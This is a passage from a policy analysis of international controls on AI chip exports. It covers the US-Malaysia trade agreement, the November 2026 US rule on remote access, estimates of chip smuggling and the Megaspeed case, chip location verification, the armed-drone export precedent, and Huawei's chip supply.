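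The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025) obliges Malaysia to cooperate through the existing regimes, to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States", and to ensure that its companies "do not backfill or undermine these controls". Malaysia is to do this through its "domestic regulatory process", so it would have to write its own rules before any company had to obey them.

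The duty to align is broad. It has no list of goods or thresholds, and it is unclear from the phrase "in force" whether it covers only the controls that existed at signing or later ones too. If it covers later ones, Malaysia has promised to copy rules it has no part in writing. For import restrictions, Article 5.1 says that the United States intends to notify Malaysia of relevant measures and that the two can agree on a timeline for matching them. Article 5.2 has no equivalent procedure for export controls.

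Malaysia's promise about backfilling resembles the regimes' no-undercut rule, but a member of the Australia Group may go ahead with a sale once it has consulted, whereas Malaysia would have to prevent the sale. Malaysia would also have to do this without denial notices, because the United States does not promise to tell it which exports have been refused.

This may not matter for a published ban. If American rules forbid selling a certain chip to any customer in China, Malaysian officials can read them. But suppose American officials refuse Larch its 10,000 chips because of a secret report about its links to a foreign army, and Larch then orders similar chips from a Malaysian distributor that has them in stock. The distributor could fill the order in good faith, and its government would have no way of knowing that the sale was a backfill.

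The agreement doesn't define backfilling either. If a Chinese company cannot buy certain chips but gets remote access to them in a Malaysian data centre, the two governments would have to agree on whether that counts as undermining the controls.

The duty binds only Malaysia, so American firms could fill an order that Malaysia had refused. In return, Malaysia gets tariff relief elsewhere in the agreement and a statement in the fourth paragraph that the United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when administering export controls.

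The agreement provides no court or arbitrator to settle disputes. A government that thinks the other has broken the agreement can act under its own law, after seeking consultations "when practicable", and either side can leave with 180 days' notice. Each side also keeps the right to add tariffs for security reasons or against unfair trade. Malaysia could therefore comply fully with Article 5.2 and still lose the lower tariff it received in exchange.

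### What became of the promise

The agreement was to take effect 60 days after both governments certified that they had completed their legal procedures, unless they chose another date. Before it took effect, the US Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs that Malaysia had sought relief from. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, reportedly declared the agreement void in March 2026.

Later statements treated the agreement as still open to ratification. In June, Johari told parliament that trade with the United States had risen 10.1% in the first four months of the year even without ratification (The Star, *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament*, 2026), so Malaysia seemed to have little reason to hurry. In July, he promised to assess the agreement and engage members of parliament before any decision (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade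 pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026).

On 25 November the US Trade Representative revived the tariff threat under a different law, proposing tariffs on 14 economies that it accused of excess manufacturing capacity. The indicative range for Malaysia was 18% to 25%, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%*, which also cited an economist who described the agreement as still unratified. Washington will set the final rate in the first quarter of 2027. A separate 10% tariff over forced labour has applied since July.

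Both sides now use the agreement as a bargaining tool. Johari says that Malaysia signed first and that the United States promised it a 19% tariff ceiling, which he thinks must include any additional duties (The Straits Times, *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027*). The United States is considering a higher rate of 25% if it finds the consultations and Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory (Malaysiakini, *'You promised us 19pct'*). The agreement could thus still influence what Malaysia does, including on export controls, even though it has never taken effect and Article 5.2 has not yet bound Malaysia to anything.

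The episode suggests that a government that promises controls in exchange for tariff relief will keep the promise only about as long as the tariff threat lasts. When the court removed the tariffs, Malaysia lost much of its reason to ratify, although chips were as dangerous as before. A government that adopts controls for its own security would not have reason to drop them when a tariff threat ends. Domestic politics may also have delayed ratification, so this case alone can't show how much the court's ruling mattered.

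Tariffs are also a blunt punishment for backfilling, because the United States is using them to press Malaysia over forced labour and industrial policy too. A penalty deters a government only if the government can avoid it by keeping its promise. If Malaysia expects a higher tariff because of its steel industry whatever it does about chips, the tariff gives it no extra reason to police its chip traders.

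### The San Francisco Declaration

A broader group of countries has tried a gentler approach. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel to secure the supply chains behind AI. On 15 November 2026 those six signed the San Francisco Declaration with India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. VOA (2026) reports that the declaration creates a shared security framework for these supply chains, but its text is much less definite than that.

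The declaration, which Tulsa Today reproduces in full, describes two things worth protecting. The first is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy supplies and communications networks. The second is "sensitive technologies", which include goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. An official in Singapore couldn't use this definition to decide whether a particular chip needs a licence, because it contains no TPP figure, no list of machines and no list of countries or companies to refuse.

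The declaration also sets no conditions that every buyer must accept. Its signatories do not promise to notify each other when they deny an export, or to consult before approving one that another signatory has refused. They reaffirm that they will cooperate on enforcing their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own. They also affirm that protecting the technologies is a shared endeavour, and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five, including one on cooperation across the supply chain and another on security and resilience.

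Those groups could eventually write a common list, and starting small has some advantages. CoCom's successors took years to develop their rules, and the signatories include countries outside Wassenaar, notably Singapore, Israel and the two Gulf states. But the Gulf states mainly buy AI chips, and their interests may differ from those of the countries that make the chips. They might welcome common conditions that guaranteed supply but resist any that let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

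The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign. A chip agreement without them would leave out ASML and TSMC. US law covers part of this gap because TSMC needs US technology, but the dispute over the MATCH Act shows that suppliers are much less willing to follow rules they did not help write.

### Chips only for countries with certified rules

In a 2025 paper on four institutions for governing frontier AI, Haydn Belfield proposes a much stronger arrangement called the Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries would first regulate their most advanced AI developers, for example by requiring risk assessments before large training runs. An International AI Agency, the counterpart of the IAEA, would certify countries whose regulation met a common standard. Countries without certification could not import advanced chips.

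Like the full-scope condition in the nuclear trade, this condition applies to the buyer's whole country rather than to one shipment. Birch's officials could look up the certificate to see whether they could sell to Larch's country at all, without first deciding how trustworthy Larch is. Other governments could also look it up and spot a forbidden sale without seeing the contract. Governments would still need some way to judge individual buyers, because a well-regulated country can contain a company that works for a foreign army.

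*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, 2023) also proposes that an International AI Organization certify whole jurisdictions. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to them. Both bans could be requirements for certification, so a supplier that undercut the export ban could be denied certification itself.

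Suppose a certified country sells accelerators to an uncertified one. Auditors find out and withdraw its certificate. Its partners then stop selling it chips and stop buying products that its firms make with AI. In the simple model of undercutting, an agreement could fail because the only penalty for cheating was a return to normal competition. Under certification, the cheater also loses other trade.

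The model can show how much this might matter. Let t be the profit that certification protects in other trade each round, as a fraction of the chip market's total profit Π. Suppose that after k rounds a cheat goes back to its normal share of the chip market, 1/n, but loses t for ever. Keeping the agreement then pays if

δᵏ ≥ (1 − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n + t).

If no other trade is at stake, t is 0 and the right-hand side is 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. With three suppliers and other trade worth as much as the whole chip market, t is 1 and the threshold falls to 0.4 if detection takes one round, or about 0.795 if it takes four. These lower thresholds hold only if the partners would impose the ban. They would also lose trade, and might hesitate if the offender were one of their largest customers.

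Trager and colleagues draw on organisations that already work in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and other countries can restrict flights from those that do it badly. The Financial Action Task Force assesses national rules on money laundering, and banks treat customers in countries on its lists with more caution. Neither body needs military force, but most governments want safe flights and access to foreign banks, whereas there is much less agreement on what makes AI regulation adequate.

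The oldest objection to such schemes is that they are cartels of the technological "haves". French officials worried about that charge when they joined the nuclear suppliers, and China makes a similar complaint about Pax Silica. VOA paraphrased its foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, as opposing "closed, exclusive groupings". Belfield's proposal answers the objection by letting any country buy advanced chips once it has certified regulation, and it would not need to restrict supply to raise prices, as an ordinary cartel does. This answer is weaker for countries that cannot afford a capable regulator. Belfield also envisages the United States and its allies training frontier models in a joint project, which he argues would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than projects led by big technology companies or single states. But if the same countries controlled both the chips and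 the leading models, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that they could keep buying chips on these terms.

The Dutch object to the MATCH Act on grounds of sovereignty, and certification would not entirely remove that objection. Trager and colleagues respond by having the international body assess countries instead of firms or individual AI projects. Each government would write its own law, license its own developers and carry out its own inspections. This is less intrusive than an American official deciding whether ASML may repair a machine in China. But a government that depends on imported chips could hardly ignore the certifying body's decision, so in practice it would have less freedom to choose its own rules than it would formally have.

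Who writes the standard therefore matters. Trager and colleagues expect the system to develop as countries come to agree on the risks and on minimum rules, rather than to begin with a standard set by a few suppliers. The suppliers may be unwilling to wait, since their advantage in chips could shrink in the meantime. Trager and colleagues also limit their proposal to civilian AI, which makes it easier for military powers to accept. But this limit leaves it unclear what auditors should do when a government transfers a data centre to its defence ministry and says they may no longer inspect it.

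## Conditions attached to AI chips, and how they are checked

Even in a country with certified AI rules, a company could resell its chips or rent them to a foreign army, so suppliers also have to attach conditions to individual sales and find a way to check them. So far the United States has written most of these conditions alone, and it has changed them several times.

### What a buyer can promise

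Suppose Alder's government decides to license the 10,000 chips that Larch ordered, with conditions. It can require Larch to name everyone who will use them, keep them in a guarded data centre with good protection against hackers, and ask before re-exporting them. A chemical company might accept similar terms for a vessel. But people can also use chips remotely, so the government may want Larch to identify its customers and their owners, and to cap the computing power it rents to some of them. It can also ask for regular proof that the chips are where Larch said they would be.

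An inspector can check the guards in an afternoon. Checking the customers is harder, because a company that Larch would have to refuse can rent chips through a cooperating firm, and the data centre's records will then show only that firm's name.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out in May that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could limit remote access to chips through licence conditions, but historically had not. A January 2026 rule on licensed sales to China was a step in that direction. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

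### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule set the broadest conditions, but no buyer ever had to meet them. BIS published the rule in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, and for the weights of the most advanced closed models. It relaxed this requirement for some buyers, depending on their country and the safeguards they accepted.

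Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes how the rule sorted countries. Buyers in 18 favoured places, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could receive chips without a licence. The most sensitive countries, such as China, faced a presumption of denial. Most others could expect approval up to a national cap, which the White House put at about 50,000 advanced chips. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security. Any single buyer could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, without a licence.

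Companies that accepted more safeguards faced fewer restrictions. An approved "universal validated end user", with headquarters in the United States or a close ally, could build data centres in most of the world without further licences. It had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. A company with 100,000 identical chips could place up to 25,000 outside the United States and allied countries, with at most 7,000 in Brazil, for example. Companies from other countries could apply for a narrower status, which covered only a set scale at specified locations.

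Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the bargain as access to large clusters of chips in return for security measures. Like the nuclear guidelines, these conditions were public, so a buyer could see how to earn better treatment. But a single government had written them, and the favoured group included only 10 of the EU's 27 members. Because goods move easily within the EU, a buyer in a capped member state could have looked for more chips in one of those 10.

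The security obligations for validated end users were due to apply from 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule containing these obligations, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so nobody found out whether buyers would have accepted the terms or gone elsewhere.

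### What the Gulf states agreed to

The Trump administration preferred individual deals. In May 2025, it signed a framework on AI cooperation with the United Arab Emirates. The fullest public account of what followed is a July 2026 announcement in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). BIS approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive advanced chips and servers without a licence. The UAE reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. BIS also cited the UAE's commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of American technology, but did not explain in the announcement how anyone would check it.

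Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence for most advanced chips, though applications carry a presumption of approval, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Even the approved companies must comply with separate American restrictions on dangerous users and uses.

Less is public about the conditions for Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, and G42, a company in the UAE. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, but the department did not publish the details.

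Keeping the conditions secret may protect confidential details about the data centres, but it does little to prevent undercutting. Another supplier that wanted to demand the same safeguards would not know what they were.

### The rule of November 2026

Since November 2023, US rules have required a licence for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this includes their subsidiaries abroad. However, BIS had long advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, because nobody ships anything to the user. A Chinese company that couldn't buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent them from a Malaysian operator.

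A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre outside the United States if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies from Macau or the 22 arms-embargoed countries. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

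An H100 rates about 15,832 TPP, so 758 of them exceed the limit of 12 million. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) makes the same calculation for other hardware.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each | Number that exceeds 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
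| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Five racks of B200 chips cost about $15 million (around $3 million a rack), a small sum for a data centre. The limit is also less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a licence.

The limit applies to the computing power that restricted companies receive, whatever the size of the data centre. Suppose Larch is a company headquartered in China, and an operator in Malaysia has chips with a TPP of 8,000 each. The operator can rent 1,500 of them to Larch, for a total TPP of exactly 12 million, but not 1,501. Moving some of the chips to a second site doesn't avoid the limit if the two sites share work, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. But if Larch rented 1,400 chips from each of five unrelated operators and ran separate jobs on them, the limit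 might not apply to the combined total.

Suppliers must get information about a data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether a restricted company owns or controls any of them. If the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before shipping. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the requirement can also apply when the data centre's direct customer is an intermediary that is not Chinese but is training advanced models for a Chinese company.

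Operators have their own duties, which continue after delivery. If an operator starts renting its existing chips to restricted companies above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission. The supplier must warn the operator of this at the time of sale (National Law Review, 2026). Operators that were already providing this much computing power have until 17 February 2027 (90 days from 19 November) to get a licence. BIS now claims authority over how a foreign company uses a chip for as long as the chip works, whereas Alder's government could do little after the vessel had left.

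The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from this requirement if the supplier reports the recipients, number and type of chips each month. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get chips without waiting for this licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait. The exemption makes export conditions a factor in commercial competition, which the nuclear suppliers tried to avoid with safeguards.

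### Gaps in the rule

The new limit doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company that has to leave a data centre in Malaysia could rent similar chips in Virginia, so the looser terms at home could bring American operators business. Before the rule came out, the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the US government might be leaving such access open deliberately, to observe Chinese companies and keep them dependent on American services.

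Another exemption covers computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos to show a user. BIS requires a report, but someone still has to verify that the chips do nothing else, because the same chips could switch from recommending videos to training a language model within a day. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites with likely Chinese tenants, earns 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance.

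The legal basis is uncertain as well. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it clear authority over cloud services. Congress has not passed it. BIS also says that its 2023 rule already covered chips in a data centre where a restricted company had remote use of more than half of the computing power, and that violators should report themselves. Operators who relied on the earlier advice may well contest that claim.

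Finally, BIS must be willing to enforce the rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year and will decide them case by case, but it has not published the factors it will weigh. The Commerce Department has mentioned import restrictions and blacklisting for governments that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

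### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Analysts convert a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit operations by that of an H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains.

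Epoch's researchers made the estimate in two ways. First, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to include undetected smuggling. Their central guess was that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, they estimated the number of sellers in China's grey market and multiplied it by what each might sell in a year, which gave 700,000.

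The two results are close, but the evidence behind them is thin. Two cases, Megaspeed and a group of employees at the server maker Supermicro, account for nearly nine-tenths of the reported chips. The market estimate borrows several assumptions from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), which searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The average stock was around 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents also starts from the CNAS work, so its rough agreement with Epoch's figure adds little evidence.

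Customs data offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (2026). Customs agencies' figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third port, but a gap of more than $3 billion is large. Individual diverted shipments are much harder to find. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that uses public records, identified 50 that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total.

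None of these figures includes remote access. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad supplied about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026, and a third of the part suitable for training the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. In April, using a different estimation model, ChinaTalk had put the overall share at more than a third. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the share to reach a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. These estimates differ, but even the lowest makes renting too large to ignore.

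ChinaTalk estimates that, by the end of 2028, the November rule would delay the growth of China's most useful computing power by a little over a month for every ten percentage points of this rented capacity it stops. Inspectors could start with three data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia, which hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

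### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, began in 2023 as the offshore unit of a Chinese gaming and cloud company, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or may have been in storage or at another site, so Epoch AI's range for the number diverted starts at zero.

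An American official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia in September 2024. The visitors worried about Nvidia equipment that was still in its original boxes, according to a summary of New York Times reporting in Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. Inspectors could not tell from a single visit whether boxed chips were waiting to be installed or would be moved elsewhere after they left.

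The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and carried out another check with the Singaporean authorities in June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. But the department did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, until 23 November 2026. Nvidia's own no-sell list bound only Nvidia, so for 17 months other sellers had no official notice that they should refuse Megaspeed's orders, a delay that denial notices are meant to prevent.

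ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* reports that Nvidia's chief executive resigned on 12 November, after press reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Some US officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence, but no court has found that she had any. Raj's *Explained* reports that Nvidia's board reinstated him on the day of the blacklisting. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department has not charged it.

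Megaspeed also reportedly rented much of its hardware to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Many people in the industry thought such rentals were legal at the time, so much of Megaspeed's business may not have involved smuggling. The Commerce Department blacklisted six other firms along with Megaspeed, and Malaysia promised to tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven. Malaysia made this commitment even though its trade agreement with the United States, which contains the promise not to backfill, was not yet in force.

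### Locating a chip from a distance

A location check could have answered some of the questions about the missing chips. The simplest method measures how long a signal takes to travel. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built in by the manufacturer and sends back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the round trip was at most about 800 kilometres and the chip must be within about 400 kilometres of the server.

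A chip smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Johor, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Johor, while a chip still in Johor could reply in one or two. The smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so the chip can only seem further away than it is. Network equipment also adds delays, so the method is too coarse to tell neighbouring cities apart, but it should usually reveal that a chip has left Malaysia for China.

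Location verification has other limits. A chip still in its box cannot respond to a check, so the rules would have to set how long a chip may go without responding before someone visits. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could respond from another machine in Johor. A chip that a Chinese company rents remotely will still pass every location check.

A registry would help with the silent chips. It would record each chip's serial number, owner and address, starting at the factory, and owners would have to report every sale or move. An inspector could then check a sample. Suppose an operator has registered 10,000 chips and secretly sold 500. If the inspector asks to see 100 randomly chosen chips, the chance that all are present is about 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If the operator had sold only 100, the chance of missing the fraud would be 37%, so the inspector would need a larger sample or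 a second visit.

Nvidia announced optional location software in December 2025, at first for its Blackwell chips. As introduced in Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on controlled chips before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, that an unauthorised user had it or that someone had tampered with it. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. For now, the November rule relies mainly on documents that suppliers collect from data centres.

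### What the feasibility studies conclude

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring or restricting AI hardware by how close they are to use. Cloud companies' billing records are available now and show which chips a customer used and for how long. In tests, software distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. Customer checks will soon be feasible, though a customer can split its work among several providers.

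Chips that securely count their own operations and stop when they reach a limit are much further off. By one published estimate, developing them would take 18 months to 4 years, and it would then take 4 more years to get enough of them into use. Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature, and that they may be ready only after chip production has spread to more countries. Ansari also argues that chips need not withstand every attack, as long as an inspector can tell afterwards that someone tampered with them.

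*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track new chips reliably, because so few factories make them. Finding chips that are already hidden is harder. Satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A data centre at the November rule's limit of 758 H100s would use less than a tenth of that power and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. The paper doesn't cover legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, such as whether a country like Malaysia would let inspectors in.

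IAEA inspectors have dealt with similar problems for decades. They check a country's declared nuclear material against their own measurements, use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits, and can detect traces of undeclared work in dust samples. A registry with seals and random visits could do much of the same for chips, but a chip leaves no comparable trace of the model it trained or the customer who rented it. Inspectors can also miss hidden nuclear sites, as Iraq's secret weapons programme showed, and a few racks of chips are easier to hide than an enrichment plant. The largest difference is that countries accept IAEA inspectors through agreements with an agency they usually belong to, while American officials do most chip inspections abroad. Those officials need the host government's cooperation, and their own government also wants American companies to sell more chips.

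## Suppliers outside the agreement, and leaders who loosen their own rules

A government that wants its companies to sell more can relax its own export conditions, and it can easily justify this if a supplier outside the agreement is selling without them. In the armed drone trade, the United States turned down buyers, China sold to them, and the United States then loosened its rules to compete.

### Armed drones

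The Missile Technology Control Regime puts large, long-range drones in its Category I, and members are supposed to apply a "strong presumption to deny" exports of them. Members have more freedom to export smaller drones, which fall into Category II. China is not a member, but it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025).

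China quickly took over the market for armed drones. According to SIPRI counts quoted in The National Interest, it exported 10 to 2 countries in 2009–13 and 153 to 13 countries in 2014–18. The United States delivered 3 and then 5 in the same periods, all to Britain. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2018* (Wezeman, Fleurant and colleagues, 2019) reports that China's total arms exports grew by only 2.7% between the two periods, so buyers were not simply switching to Chinese weapons in general.

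The United Arab Emirates accounted for 22.1% of China's drone sales up to 2018 and Saudi Arabia for 19.3%, according to *Drone Transfers Data* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The United States had refused both countries' requests for large drones (Kimball 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*).

China's terms were also looser. From 2015, American policy required buyers of military drones to respect international law and not to use them for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. The United States could cut off spare parts and ammunition. Al Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* quotes a retired Chinese general, Xu Guangyu, who considered it a selling point that China makes no demands about a buyer's "status and internal policies".

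Eighteen countries acquired armed drones between 2011 and 2019, according to research by Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann presented in the Al Majalla article. Eleven bought them from China, and nine of those eleven were not democracies. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), a statistical study covering 1994 to 2019, found that a country's type of government had no significant effect on whether it acquired armed drones until 2010. After that, non-democracies became significantly more likely to acquire them, which the study attributes to China's entry into the market. Eighteen countries is a small number to generalise from, but the timing is consistent with that explanation.

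The regime's rules explain only part of this. China says its export models fall just below the Category I limits, so it could sell them and still claim to be following the guidelines. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told reporters in 2020 that buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones, to which the presumption of denial doesn't apply. American firms could have competed for some of those orders under the existing rules. The US government's concerns about how buyers would use the drones probably mattered too.

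From 2017 the United States asked the other members to relax the rules for some drones, and revised its proposal several times to meet their objections. On 24 July 2020 it announced, without their agreement, that it would treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, including the Reaper, the main American armed drone. The White House argued that the old standards gave an unfair advantage to countries outside the regime. The administration soon approved sales of armed drones to Taiwan and the UAE, and President Biden kept the policy.

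In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it does fighter aircraft exports. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, reports that the change could allow the sale of more than 100 Reapers that Saudi Arabia requested that spring. An American official said the aim was to lead the market "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China".

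The 2020 change probably did not win back much of the market. In 2023 DT Next reported SIPRI figures showing that China had delivered 282 combat drones to 17 countries over the previous decade, while the United States had delivered 12, all to France and Britain. Deliveries can follow approvals by years, so the American figure may still rise. But the change weakened the rule immediately, because any other member could now reinterpret it too. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could later help justify relaxing them for missiles.

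### What Huawei can make and sell

China's drones were less advanced than American ones, but they were good enough for many buyers and China could make plenty of them. Its AI chips are also less advanced, and so far there are too few even for Chinese buyers.

The table compares chips by TPP, calculated from the companies' announced speeds. The figures for Huawei's Ascend chips and Nvidia's R200 come from specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

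| Chip | Release | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Late 2023 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia B300 | Late 2025 | 54,000 |
| Nvidia R200 | Late 2026 | 140,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 16,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | 2028 | 56,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 980 | 2029 | 112,000 |

If Huawei keeps to its plans, its chip for early 2027 will roughly match one that Nvidia released in 2023. The 2028 and 2029 figures somewhat overstate Huawei's progress because they are based on 4-bit operations, which suit running models better than training them. On 8-bit operations, the Ascend 970 would rate only about 28,800.

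Huawei compensates by linking thousands of chips so that they work as one computer. This uses much more electricity, and Tom's Hardware expects that to put off buyers who can get Nvidia or AMD chips. DeepSeek still trains its models largely on Nvidia hardware and uses more Chinese chips to run them, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*.

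Huawei's total output in 2026 isn't public, but there are signs of a severe shortage. Huawei raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60%, and DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of them at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. In September Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that "we do not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China". Huawei therefore had no plan to expand fully abroad, though it was supplying limited quantities to countries he did not name.

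Malaysia considered Huawei's older Ascend 910C chips for a government project worth about $494 million, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. A purchase would be the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. Huawei was also competing to build a data centre for the Egyptian government, and in June it was considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America, as Patrick (2026) reported in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.

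Huawei has not published its terms for these buyers, so it's unclear whether they would have to accept any safeguards. Malaysia wants the project to give it more control over national data, which suggests it would not welcome a supplier's inspectors. The United States has tried to impose its own condition by warning that using the Ascend 910C anywhere could violate American export rules.

Even with a shortage of chips, a supplier could still undercut a particular refusal. The Ascend 950DT has about the same TPP as each of the 10,000 chips that Alder's government refused to let Larch have. Filling that order would take only 6% of the number of chips that DeepSeek plans to install. Huawei can't yet replace American suppliers across a whole country, but it could supply a few restricted buyers if the Chinese government thought them important enough.

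### Selling to the country the controls are aimed at

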